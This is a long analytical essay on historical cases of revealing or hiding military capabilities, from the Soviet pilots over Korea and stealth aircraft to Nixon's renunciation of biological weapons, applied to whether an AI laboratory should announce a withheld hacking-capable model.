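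Two Soviet displays in 1957 show the difference between proving a capability and claiming one. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as important, hurried the American programme, which launched a satellite four months later. Also in October, Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He meant to discourage the Americans, but they believed they were far behind and built faster. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. If so, a laboratory that makes vague claims about a withheld model could alarm its rivals more than one that publishes its test results.

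Disclosing a large lead reduces risk in these models because a state that knows it is far behind competes less. Recent work gives some reason to doubt this. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that can race or pause, the leading state may pause while it is ahead, but the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development in a simplified race.

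### How well the models fit 1950

The models do help show where the two sides in Washington disagreed. Supporters of the Super thought that giving it up might amount to surrender, which in the models means an enmity close to 1. Oppenheimer's committee thought that atomic bombs would make up for finishing second, which implies much lower enmity and a much safer race.

Other assumptions in the models fit this case less well. In the models, disaster comes from a careless winner whose project goes wrong, but the committee mainly feared that the weapon would work as intended and that somebody would use it on cities. The models also end when one side wins, whereas both countries built the bomb and went on testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser's precautions matter too, and find the race more dangerous because each side gains less from its own precautions.

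Both models fix each side's capability in advance, which is a more serious problem for judging announcements. In the models, a team can become more or less careful when it hears news about a rival, but it cannot learn anything from that news. Soviet physicists, by contrast, learned which design to pursue after Bravo. The models therefore leave out imitation, one of the main ways an announcement can do harm. As Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, they also treat disclosure as a given rather than a choice made by one side. Nor do they let a team decline to race, which was the choice that the advisers put to Truman.

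Several newer works leave room for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They reject these payoffs, arguing that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too and may not bring dominance. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible for AI, partly because each side's conduct influences the other's. Sakharov claimed that the Soviet Union of 1950 was certain to race and that American conduct would not have influenced it.

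The majority of Oppenheimer's committee based its case against the hydrogen bomb on the "extreme dangers to mankind", but the size of a danger does not always restrain rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such a danger does not slow a race, because a state suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival moves first, so the harm does not affect its decision. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the risk depends on how far the leading firm's AI has moved ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses therefore makes itself safer. Firms race when the risk is low, but can hold back out of self-interest when it is high enough. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

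In that middle range, restraint also depends on how quickly a firm can see that its rival has stopped holding back. A firm that speeds up in secret benefits from its lead until the other notices and starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint survives only if this delay stays below a certain limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how rivals could verify restraint in AI, has a similar threshold. The result of its main example holds if a leader that abandons restraint must make at least 15.5 months' worth of full-speed progress before the follower can no longer contest the race.

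Fermi and Rabi had a similar margin in mind. Their committee expected that a working Super might take many tests, which would probably expose a country that was cheating before it had a reliable weapon. Years of theoretical work could still go unseen, as Soviet work did from 1946. AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, because a laboratory can train a model and test its abilities without outsiders noticing. A laboratory that announces a withheld model gives rivals some of that missing information, but only about its own work up to the announcement.

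## Soviet pilots over Korea and the secrets that rivals keep for each other

Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea for more than two years, and both governments hid it from the public. The war began in June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded the South and an American-led United Nations force came to the South's defence. By October that force was overrunning the North, and North Korea's allies had to decide how openly to help. China sent a huge army across the border, while the Soviet Union sent pilots but denied doing so.

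Stalin had promised Mao Zedong that Soviet forces would handle the air war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991) reports that he had broken that promise by 10 October because he feared American air power and did not want to provide a pretext for a nuclear attack. He offered limited air support instead, and pulled Soviet advisers out of North Korean divisions in case the enemy captured one. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley* dates the first Soviet combat missions over North Korea to early November. The pilots flew the MiG-15, a new jet that outclassed most of the American fighters there.

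The Soviet pilots flew aircraft with North Korean or Chinese markings. They wore North Korean uniforms, or Chinese ones according to The Washington Times (2003). They were supposed to speak Korean on the radio. Few if any understood it, so they carried small tablets with common Korean messages spelled out in Cyrillic letters, but in combat they lapsed into Russian. Commanders gradually relaxed these rules but kept others that made capture less likely, such as a ban on flying over the Yellow Sea. In May 1951, a Soviet lieutenant who had ejected over UN-held territory killed himself rather than be taken prisoner.

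*Secret Wars* (2018), a book by the political scientist Austin Carson, estimates that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in the Korean air war, many of them in anti-aircraft units. On 12 April 1951 Soviet pilots shot down three B-29 bombers during a raid on a bridge at Sinuiju, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the Americans then stopped bombing the area for three months. Soviet records credit the Soviet forces with destroying 1,097 enemy aircraft, far more than the 139 losses in air combat that the US Air Force acknowledged.

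### What Washington knew

American intelligence saw through the disguise early. Reconnaissance aircraft spotted 122 MiGs arriving in northeastern China in August 1950, according to another article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. An American who monitored Soviet radio recalled in American Heritage that he and his colleagues heard the same voices every day and recognized them at once when the call signs changed. CIA's *Communists Prepare to Expand Korean Air War* (1951) describes a Soviet-operated radar network, first detected in December 1950, that guided fighters towards UN aircraft. According to Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), the intelligence agencies had concluded by early 1952 that the UN and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war" involving as many as 30,000 Russians.

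The government told the public none of this. According to The Washington Times, General Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, misled the public about who was flying the MiGs, and the pilots under him knew it. Paul Nitze, then in charge of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that officials kept the secret because, if they disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation", and they did not want a war with the Soviet Union (quoted by Korean War Educator).

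Washington also kept quiet to protect its radio eavesdropping. Saying how it knew would have encouraged Soviet pilots to be more careful on the radio, and American eavesdroppers were already struggling after frequencies changed in 1951 and 1952. But officials could have cited what American pilots saw and heard without mentioning the listening stations, so Nitze's explanation probably accounts for more of the secrecy. Soviet veterans began to talk in 1989, and the United States released the main intelligence documents about half a century after the war.

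### Why a government would keep its enemy's secret

Carson thinks the United States concealed the Soviet operation to keep the war limited. Most theories of secrecy suppose that a government hides things from its enemies, or from voters who would oppose a war, and neither motive explains this case. In Carson's account, leaders who want a limited war do not fully control their own country's response. When people learn that a foreign power is killing their soldiers, they demand retaliation. A leader who gives in creates the same demand on the other side, and the war can grow even though neither leader wanted it to. Carson thinks dictators face this pressure too, from the elites around them.

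A hidden attack creates no such demand, because the public does not know about it. The enemy government usually finds out, and must then decide whether to expose the operation. Exposure would embarrass the attacker, but it would also prompt calls for retaliation at home. A government that fears a wider war therefore has reason to keep quiet, at least while nobody else seems likely to reveal the secret. Carson calls this collusion, though Winter-Levy notes that he mostly means tacit cooperation.

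The concealment also gave each government evidence of the other's intentions. American officials might have taken the arrival of Soviet pilots as the start of a general attack. The disguises and the limits on where the pilots flew suggested instead that Stalin cared enough to fight but wanted to contain the fighting, and the American silence suggested the same about Truman. *Secret Wars* (Shulsky, 2019), a review of the book, describes another benefit of concealment, that leaders who have not promised their publics victory can more easily accept a disappointing settlement.

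Carson tested the theory on interventions in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. By his own count, it correctly explains what governments chose and why in 12 of 16 cases. *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) collects responses from three political scientists who admire the book but doubt parts of the argument. John Schuessler asks why hawks would have so much influence if a great-power war would be a disaster for everyone. He suspects that governments fight secretly only where they can accept losing, and would not expect it in a war over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks points out that a democratic leader who intervenes in secret risks looking weak to voters, who see no action, and risks a scandal if the intervention leaks. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, rejects explanations based mainly on risk and argues that states use covert action to shape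 the stories about threats that matter to the audiences keeping them in power.

China's intervention in the Korean War was too large to hide, as Dan Reiter observes in the roundtable, and it killed many Americans. Washington still treated the Chinese airfields across the border as sanctuaries. Secrecy about the Soviet pilots probably made restraint easier for Truman, but the Chinese case suggests that he might have shown restraint without it. The Soviet case was more dangerous, however, because the Soviet Union had atomic bombs by then.

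### Known but not acknowledged

Many American airmen knew they were fighting Soviet pilots, but their government did not have to respond because neither side had officially acknowledged it. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that scholars have long confused two questions about covert action: whether outsiders can tell which state is responsible, and whether that state admits it. British officials distinguished the two in 1964, calling an operation "untraceable" if nobody would suspect Britain or be able to prove its role, and "deniable" if ministers could still deny it in Parliament despite reasonable evidence. Combined with Carson's theory, this distinction gives four situations.

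| Who knows | Example | Pressure on the rival's leaders to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Only the state that acts | An operation that never comes to light | None |
| The rival government, but not the wider public | Soviet pilots over Korea | Little |
| The public too, but the state admits nothing | American aid to Afghan fighters in the 1980s | Some |
| Everyone, and the state admits it | The American ground war in South Vietnam | Most |

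The third situation, an open secret, is the hardest to explain because the denial fools nobody. One advantage is that leaders can decline to discuss something that nobody has confirmed. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich think the lack of acknowledgement helped to defuse a possible crisis. Winter-Levy points to a legal advantage, citing the legal scholar Alexandra Perina's argument that an act a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops. Reiter objects that Carson describes what the pretence achieves, but not why people who all know the truth find it easier to live with when nobody states it.

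### Messages sent in secret

*Covert Communication*, by Carson and Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders use covert action to convey their intentions, which requires that the target both understand the message and believe it. Fearon's argument about costly signals seems to leave little room for such secret messages. A public threat is more credible because a leader who backs down from it looks foolish at home, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. A secret act carries no such penalty unless it leaks. Secret aid can still be convincing because a bluffer would have to pay for it too. In Angola in the 1970s, Washington and Moscow secretly supported opposite sides, and each judged the other's commitment by watching its aid rise or fall.

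A rival is less certain to understand the message. In the mid-1960s Britain sent the SAS, its special forces, on secret raids against Indonesia, partly as a warning. Communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not have the intended effect. Egypt understood Britain's covert campaign against Egyptian forces in Yemen much better, and President Nasser even sent the organisers a Christmas card.

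An open secret can also make a state seem to be doing more than it is. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have removed an incentive for the Soviet Union to seek a political solution. Britain was hinting at more covert action than it was taking. Cormac and Aldrich see a similar effect in Western fears of Russia, whose unacknowledged operations have helped it look more powerful than it is. They also warn that rumours are hard to control and can raise tension in the long run.

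Private words are harder to believe than secret aid, because a government can say them without giving anything up. This is the main objection to quiet diplomacy, and Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, accepts that private threats between bitter adversaries sometimes change nobody's mind. But he also lists several reasons why they can work. One, which he credits to Anne Sartori, is that if a government bluffs in private, nobody may believe its next threat. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, adds that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, even if nobody else hears it. A government that cares little about the dispute will not want to run that risk, so a private threat is some evidence that the government making it does care.

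*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) shows why a private threat may succeed even when it is less credible than a public one. In its model, both governments face a domestic audience, so a public threat makes it harder for the sender to back down but also more humiliating for the other side to give way.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a government would lose 20 by conceding a dispute and 50 if it resisted and the other side carried out its threat. If it resists a bluff, it loses nothing. If the threat is private and the government thinks it is 50 percent likely to be real, the expected loss from resisting is 25, so the government concedes. A public threat might seem 90 percent likely to be real, which raises the expected loss from resisting to 45. But if conceding in public adds a loss of 30 from humiliation, the government would lose 50 by conceding, so it resists. The private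 threat works better here, even though it is less believable, because the government can concede without being humiliated.

### Whom a laboratory should tell

A laboratory that announces a withheld model tells its own government, rival governments, legislatures and voters all at once. If the model can break into the software that hospitals and banks use, legislators will want to know what ministers are doing about it. Officials in a rival country may have to explain why they have no such model. A private briefing can give officials, outside testers or software makers the same facts without forcing them to respond in public.

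In Carson's theory, this public pressure is dangerous because the obvious response to an attack is retaliation. Leaders who learn of a withheld model have more options, such as paying for software repairs, regulating laboratories, or spending more to build such models themselves. Public pressure helps when it leads to repairs, and a government that has ignored a private warning may not act without it.

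The cheap-talk objection is weaker for a laboratory briefing its own government than for a state threatening an enemy. Officials can ask to test the model, and they will trust the laboratory less next time if it exaggerates. A foreign government would have more reason to suspect a boast or a trap, and the laboratory could hardly hand over the model to prove its claim. Published test results would be more convincing, but a laboratory gains little from convincing a rival government, since it is not trying to deter anyone. It should worry more about whether a briefing reaches people who understand it. An official with no technical staff may do no more with a warning about automated attacks than Indonesian commanders did with the SAS raids.

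A briefing can also leak. Two governments controlled most of the official evidence about the Korean air war, whereas employees, testers, customers and competitors may all know about a withheld model. Winter-Levy thinks Carson says too little about how smartphones, commercial satellites and private investigators have made secrets harder to keep. A leak would make the model an open secret, which states sometimes find useful but which could leave a laboratory worse off than either silence or a clear announcement. Rivals and attackers would have heard enough to start work, while software makers would have only rumours, possibly exaggerated, to justify urgent repairs. A laboratory that relies on private briefings would therefore do well to have a public statement ready.

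Voters might also ask why a company and their government had kept the matter from them. In his reply to Weeks, Carson suggests that a closed-door briefing to a congressional committee can reassure hawkish legislators that a president is acting. Such briefings might also allow some democratic oversight of a secret about an AI model, although the legislators could not discuss them with their constituents.

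The comparison with Korea is weakest on hostility. Soviet pilots were killing Americans, but a laboratory that withholds a model has attacked nobody, so public demand for a response should be weaker and less likely to lead to violence. Carson's theory would apply much more directly if the laboratory's government secretly used the model against another country's computers.

Disclosure would also be more useful to the public in the case of an AI model. American civilians in 1951 could not have made themselves safer by learning who was flying the MiGs, and the airmen in danger already knew. People who run vulnerable software can install updates or disconnect old equipment, but they may not bother unless they know the danger has grown. A government could warn them without mentioning a particular model, but they hear advice to update their software all the time and would have little reason to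 treat this warning differently.

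## American submarine hunting and stealth aircraft: when states reveal secret weapons

Washington and Moscow could both keep quiet about the pilots over Korea because each already knew what the other was doing. A new weapon is usually known at first only to its owner, who has to decide whether to reveal it to the other side. Most earlier scholars expected the owner to hide any weapon that depends on secrecy. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that in a long peacetime competition a state can sometimes gain more by revealing such a weapon. Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which the US Navy kept secret in the 1960s and publicised in the 1980s.

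### What a state weighs before revealing a weapon

A state that hides a capability preserves its effectiveness for war, but according to the abstract of *Conceal or Reveal*, the adversary remains "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Green and Long expect the decision to hide or reveal a capability to depend on whether the state has another way of doing the same job and how easily the adversary could counter it. They say a capability can be duplicated when its owner could replace it, not when the adversary could copy it.

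| | The adversary could counter it quickly | The adversary would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| The state has other ways of doing the job | Depends on the case | Reveal it if there is something to gain |

In an earlier article, Green and Long gave an example from each extreme. One was CANOPY WING, which East German intelligence sources described as an American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. The weapon would have been extremely valuable in a war, and Soviet engineers could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily, so Washington gave no hint of it.

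After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that the Soviet government was lying. The United States had other sources of that kind. The Soviet Air Defence Forces would have needed expensive new procedures and encryption to stop the eavesdropping, and they were powerful enough to resist the change.

A simple formula, which is not Green and Long's own, combines the two considerations. Let *V* be the capability's value in a war, *p* the chance of war, *u* the share of the job that nothing else could do, and *f* the chance that the adversary, once told, fixes the weakness before the war. The expected loss from revealing the capability is *p* × *u* × *f* × *V*.

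Suppose *V* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1. Revealing a capability with *u* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.8 loses 72, while revealing one with both values at 0.2 loses only 4. A political gain of 20 would justify revealing the second but not the first. If one value is high and the other low, the loss is 16 or 18, so a small error in the estimates could reverse the decision.

The gain from revealing a weapon depends on timing. On the International Security podcast, Long said that in a major war a state will use what it has. In a crisis it can reveal a weapon to make the adversary back down, but the adversary may then fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. He thinks peacetime is better because the gains can last, for instance if the adversary changes the kind of forces it builds.

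### Hunting Soviet submarines

The first Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail fairly close to the United States to threaten it. The US Navy became very good at finding and following them. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by the same two scholars, argues that such submarines were much easier to find than most analysts believed. In the 1960s, this tracking also gave Washington warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, which it had few other ways to get. American officials guarded the secret closely because they thought the Soviet navy could make its submarines quieter if it learned how exposed they were.

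John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, ran a spy ring that showed the Soviet government how vulnerable its submarines were to American tracking, while the American public still knew nothing about it. Long describes a lengthy and very expensive Soviet response. After some odd interim designs, the Soviet navy adopted much longer-range missiles and kept the submarines that carried them in defended waters near home, which Western analysts called bastions. The United States took years to recover part of its ability to track them.

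Walker's information was probably not the only cause. Holmes notes that Soviet leaders had long preferred defence and that better missiles let them act on this preference. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, explain that Soviet admirals judged everything by its effect on the nuclear balance, even in a conventional war. On that view, protecting the missile submarines mattered more than attacking enemy shipping, so the Soviet navy had reason to want longer-range missiles even without Walker's information.

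American admirals long expected the Soviet navy to attack ships crossing the Atlantic, as Germany had done in the Second World War. Analysts at CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, concluded from Soviet military writings that most of the fleet would instead stay home to guard the missile submarines. One admiral reportedly asked, "What are those guys smoking over there?" In the late 1970s secret sources high in the Soviet government confirmed the analysts' view, and by 1982 the American intelligence agencies had accepted it.

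The Navy then built a public strategy around it. It sent attack submarines towards Soviet waters in well-publicised groups, held aircraft carrier exercises in the northern seas and reportedly practised sinking Soviet missile submarines under the polar ice. In January 1986 the head of the Navy, Admiral James Watkins, set out the strategy in a naval magazine.

The Navy wanted Soviet commanders to respond by defending the bastions even more heavily. American intelligence estimated that the defence would occupy nearly all of the two strongest Soviet fleets and perhaps two-thirds of their attack submarines. Forces guarding the bastions could not threaten convoys to Europe.

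Long argues that American officials became more open because they had grown confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines, whatever they learned. A former policymaker told him and Green that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial strength and convince them that it was too high to climb.

The Navy may have had a different reason for openness from the one Long gives. If the American advantage in submarine hunting was shrinking, the Navy risked less by talking about it. In 1985 Watkins told The Christian Science Monitor that Soviet submariners were "closing a differential that was significant 10 years ago", though he was defending a budget and had reason to stress Soviet progress. Cote's *The Third Battle* calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American submarine hunting and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity".

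Soviet leaders may also have learned little from the announcements. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) reviewed fifteen years of American statements and concluded that a reasonable analyst would already have expected attacks on Soviet missile submarines. The exercises added evidence that the Navy could carry out such attacks.

Long judges the publicity "fairly effective", but the remark about the mountain describes American intentions rather than Soviet decisions. The Soviet submarines had moved into the bastions before the publicity began, so their presence there does not show that the publicity worked. The strategy was also risky. Critics feared that in a crisis Soviet leaders might fire their submarines' missiles early rather than lose them. Admiral William Small, who had helped oversee the work behind the strategy, recalled that the Navy never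 took a position on where deterrence ended and provocation began.

### Radar-jamming foil and the fear of imitation

Green and Long's two considerations both concern what the owner would lose if the adversary fixed its weakness. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the separate danger that a revealed technology may spread. An adversary that cannot counter a weapon may still be able to build it. Long has called the two considerations a starting point rather than a complete list, so a third could be added to the theory. Imitation was a lesser worry with submarine tracking because American officials already expected the Soviet navy to catch up soon.

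In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each held back a simple weapon for fear that the other would copy it. By 1942 scientists in both countries had found that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would cover a radar screen with false echoes. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half the wavelength. The German Würzburg radar used a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so strips of about 27 centimetres would jam it.

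Foil was cheap, and anyone who picked up a strip could copy it. Britain and Germany each kept the technique secret from the other, though both already had it. British commanders feared that German bombers would use it over England, and Hermann Göring, who led the German air force, reportedly banned further tests in case the British found out.

Britain waited until July 1943 to use the foil. By then Germany had few bombers left to send against England, and Britain was expecting a new night-fighter radar that foil would disturb less. On the night of 24 July, 791 British bombers dropped foil on their way to attack Hamburg. Britain lost 12 of them, or 1.5 percent. It had lost about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city, and at that rate it would have lost about 48 aircraft that night. The raids on Hamburg over the following days killed more than 30,000 people.

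The Germans responded as feared. Within weeks their fighter crews were relying less on radar and more on searchlights and firelight to find bombers, and in early 1944 many of their fighters carried a new radar with a much longer wavelength. German bombers also dropped foil over England, but there were too few bombers to do comparable damage.

The British delay made sense only while Germany might not have known about the foil. Once German scientists had discovered it too, silence could at most delay Germany's use of it, and Göring was already doing that himself. Waiting did give Britain time to make its own radar less vulnerable, and a laboratory could similarly use a delay to get the most important software repaired before announcing a model. A model is much harder to copy than foil because a rival laboratory needs computing power and skilled staff. But if the rival already has a comparable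 model, silence prevents very little imitation.

### How the Pentagon revealed stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft have shapes and materials that return very little of a radar's signal. The Pentagon revealed that it was developing them years before it showed one to the public, so the case shows that a government can disclose that a capability exists without disclosing how it works. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020) includes the case in a comparison of three ways to develop a weapon. In a standard programme, the government announces the weapon at the start and publishes more as work proceeds. In a classified programme, it hides the weapon or its main features to delay a countermeasure. In what Mahnken calls selective disclosure, it reveals something to make the adversary react.

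His example of a standard programme is the B-1 bomber, which the United States designed to fly under Soviet radar. American planners had good reason to expect the Soviet government to buy more air defences in response, which already took about 15 percent of its military budget. They welcomed this because money spent on air defence could not be spent on weapons to attack the West.

In June 1975 *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying for studies of a stealth aircraft, one that could evade radar. The Pentagon then classified the work and flew a test aircraft in 1977. On 22 August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He did not mention the F-117, the stealth attack aircraft that Lockheed was already building.

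Brown's reasons were partly political. President Carter had cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and faced criticism for it during an election campaign. The F-117 would also soon need more money than the Pentagon could easily hide. The announcement shocked the programme's managers.

The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988, just after that year's election. Secrecy limited its use. In 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, kept it out of an attack on Libya to avoid revealing that it existed. For the larger B-2 stealth bomber, the Air Force ranked security above performance, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost. The Air Force displayed the B-2 in public twelve days after the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117.

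From 1980, Soviet leaders knew that stealth aircraft were coming but lacked the details they needed to defeat them. Holmes recommends this kind of partial disclosure and thinks Green and Long obscure it by using "capability" to mean hardware, when it should mean the ability to do something. But Green and Long had already pointed out that the United States apparently managed to reveal stealth aircraft while keeping the details secret. French intelligence had obtained a list of the Western technology that Soviet spies were looking for, and American officials allegedly used it to feed the spies misleading details. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft.

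American officials could also estimate how long the secret would remain useful, because they knew more than most governments do about how fast an adversary could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 intelligence estimate found that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade.

After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 percent a year. This fits the American aim of drawing Soviet money into defence, but it does not show how much the announcements achieved, because the F-117 was still officially secret for most of that time and Soviet leaders were also reacting to the B-1, press reports and information from their own spies.

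Mahnken proposes five criteria for deciding whether to reveal a capability. They lead to different conclusions for a state than for a laboratory whose model is good at hacking.

| Criterion | Stealth in the 1980s | An announced hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| How important the rival thinks it is | Very, because Soviet air defence relied on radar | Very, for anyone who depends on vulnerable software |
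| How the rival's bureaucracy will react | By spending more on air defence | By paying for repairs, or for a model of its own |
| How quickly others can counter it | Perhaps in a decade | Often quickly for one flaw, slowly for old equipment |
| How much effort that takes | New radars, missiles and fighters across the country | Little for one flaw, a great deal for all of them |
| How soon the owner can take the next step | Soon, since the B-2 followed the F-117 | Soon, if the laboratory is already training a stronger model |

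If rivals can counter a weapon quickly and cheaply, a state has reason to keep it secret. A laboratory with a dangerous model has reason to disclose it in the same situation, because it wants others to adopt the countermeasures. The laboratory's main worry is the bureaucratic reaction, because a foreign government may fund its own model instead of countermeasures.

Selective disclosure can also involve deception. In 1983 and 1984 the United States tested an interceptor against incoming missile warheads. Officials planned to blow up the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit, but the first three attempts missed too widely for this to work. For the fourth, they removed the explosive and illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it.

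Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but the evidence Mahnken quotes from their ambassador is about President Reagan's public statement on it, not the rigged test. The Pentagon abandoned the deception partly because its discovery would have made people doubt American technology in general. A laboratory that exaggerated a withheld model would run the same risk.

### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

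Long and Mahnken both think peacetime is the best time to reveal a weapon, but the US Air Force has long been interested in doing so during crises. In 1982 it asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, how revealing hidden capabilities might strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis, according to Lewis's *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (1989).

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu find three situations in which revealing a secret weapon during a crisis can benefit a state. It can take the place of military action, reduce the danger when each side is raising the risk of war to make the other give way, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. They rely on a mathematical model of bargaining because most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical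 record uneven and biased (reprinted in The Republic of Agora, 2024).

The formula for the cost of revealing a capability helps explain the disagreement. In a crisis, the chance of war (*p*) is higher, but the adversary is less likely to repair its weakness before the fighting starts (*f*) because it has less time. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while *f* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the cost of revealing the capability falls from 72 in peacetime to 45. This counts only the war that the crisis might cause, whereas Long is worried about the next dispute, by which time the adversary will have made the repair. A government facing an immediate war may reasonably accept that loss, and Long allows that gaining a couple of years is sometimes worthwhile.

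How quickly the adversary can repair a weakness also matters. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Kennedy administration let Khrushchev know that it had seen through his claims about Soviet missiles and knew the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union could not build enough missiles to change that before the crisis ended. Revealing a secret software flaw to send such a message would be a much worse choice, because the adversary might fix it within days.

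### What deterrence requires

Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the adversary's belief in both. When a state has just revealed a capability, the adversary must also judge whether it will still work. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from an attack and lose *D* if the other side used the revealed capability in reply. Let *b* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the capability is real, *s* the chance that a real capability still works after being revealed, and *w* the chance that the other side then uses it. The threat deters the attack if *b* × *s* × *w* × *D* is larger than *G*.

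If the attacker puts *b* at 0.8 and the other two at 0.5, the product is 0.2, and the threatened loss must be more than five times the gain to deter an attack. If any of the three is zero, no threatened loss is large enough to deter. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a retaliation system like Dr. Strangelove's doomsday machine, but kept it secret for some time. While the Americans did not know about Perimetr, *b* was zero and the system could not deter them.

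An AI laboratory can get others to believe its claims more easily than many states can. Military displays can mislead. In 1955, the Soviet air force flew a small fleet of bombers past spectators in a way that made it look much larger. A laboratory can let outsiders test its model, and it can describe the flaws the model found after software makers have repaired them. Before then, it can publish cryptographic proof that it has a finding.

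Survival is more complicated, because a model is different from any single attack it writes. A software repair can make one attack useless, but the model can look for another flaw, much as American industry could build another submarine. If the laboratory succeeds in getting software repaired, however, the model will find fewer flaws to exploit and the threat will weaken. That is the laboratory's goal, but its home government may lose flaws that it wanted to use against other countries.

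A laboratory does not meet the condition of will because it cannot retaliate. Its government could, but attackers would have to believe that the government had access to the model and was willing to use it. A laboratory that promises to keep its model for defence reassures the public but makes attackers less likely to believe this, which weakens any threat of retaliation.

Deterrence can also work by denial, where the attacker gives up because it expects to fail, without anyone having to retaliate. If a ransomware group expects to break into one target in five instead of one in two, many attacks will no longer be worth the effort. But such a group can find out how secure its targets are by trying to break in, so it doesn't need to rely on a laboratory's press release. An announcement therefore deters it mainly by getting software fixed.

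## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In 1969 President Richard Nixon said that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease. This claim was harder to prove than the one the US Navy wanted Soviet leaders to believe in the 1980s, that it could sink their submarines. The Army had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the late 1960s it had a stockpile of five germs and two toxins, which are poisons that living things make.

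On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he limited American research to defence, asked the Department of Defense how to dispose of the stocks and backed the principles of a British draft treaty. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970. He kept the country's chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first. He hoped other countries would follow the American example, as Oppenheimer's committee had hoped twenty years earlier.

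### Why Nixon gave them up

In 1963 an officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory, told Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, that germ weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalled concluding that the last thing the United States should want was "a super cheap strategic weapon". The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap substitute would take away an advantage. Meselson thought this argument was unanswerable, and he put it to Henry Kissinger, a friend who became Nixon's national security adviser. He also told a Senate committee that germ weapons were useless in a major war between nuclear powers but had advantages for poor and small countries, according to *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

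Arms control officials already shared the worry in 1966, when Adrian Fisher proposed in his *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the United States do nothing to encourage other states to acquire lethal chemical or biological weapons, and that it tell the public very little about its own arsenal. Meselson also circulated his papers privately because he feared that public warnings would give people the idea, and al-Qaeda did later take an interest in such weapons.

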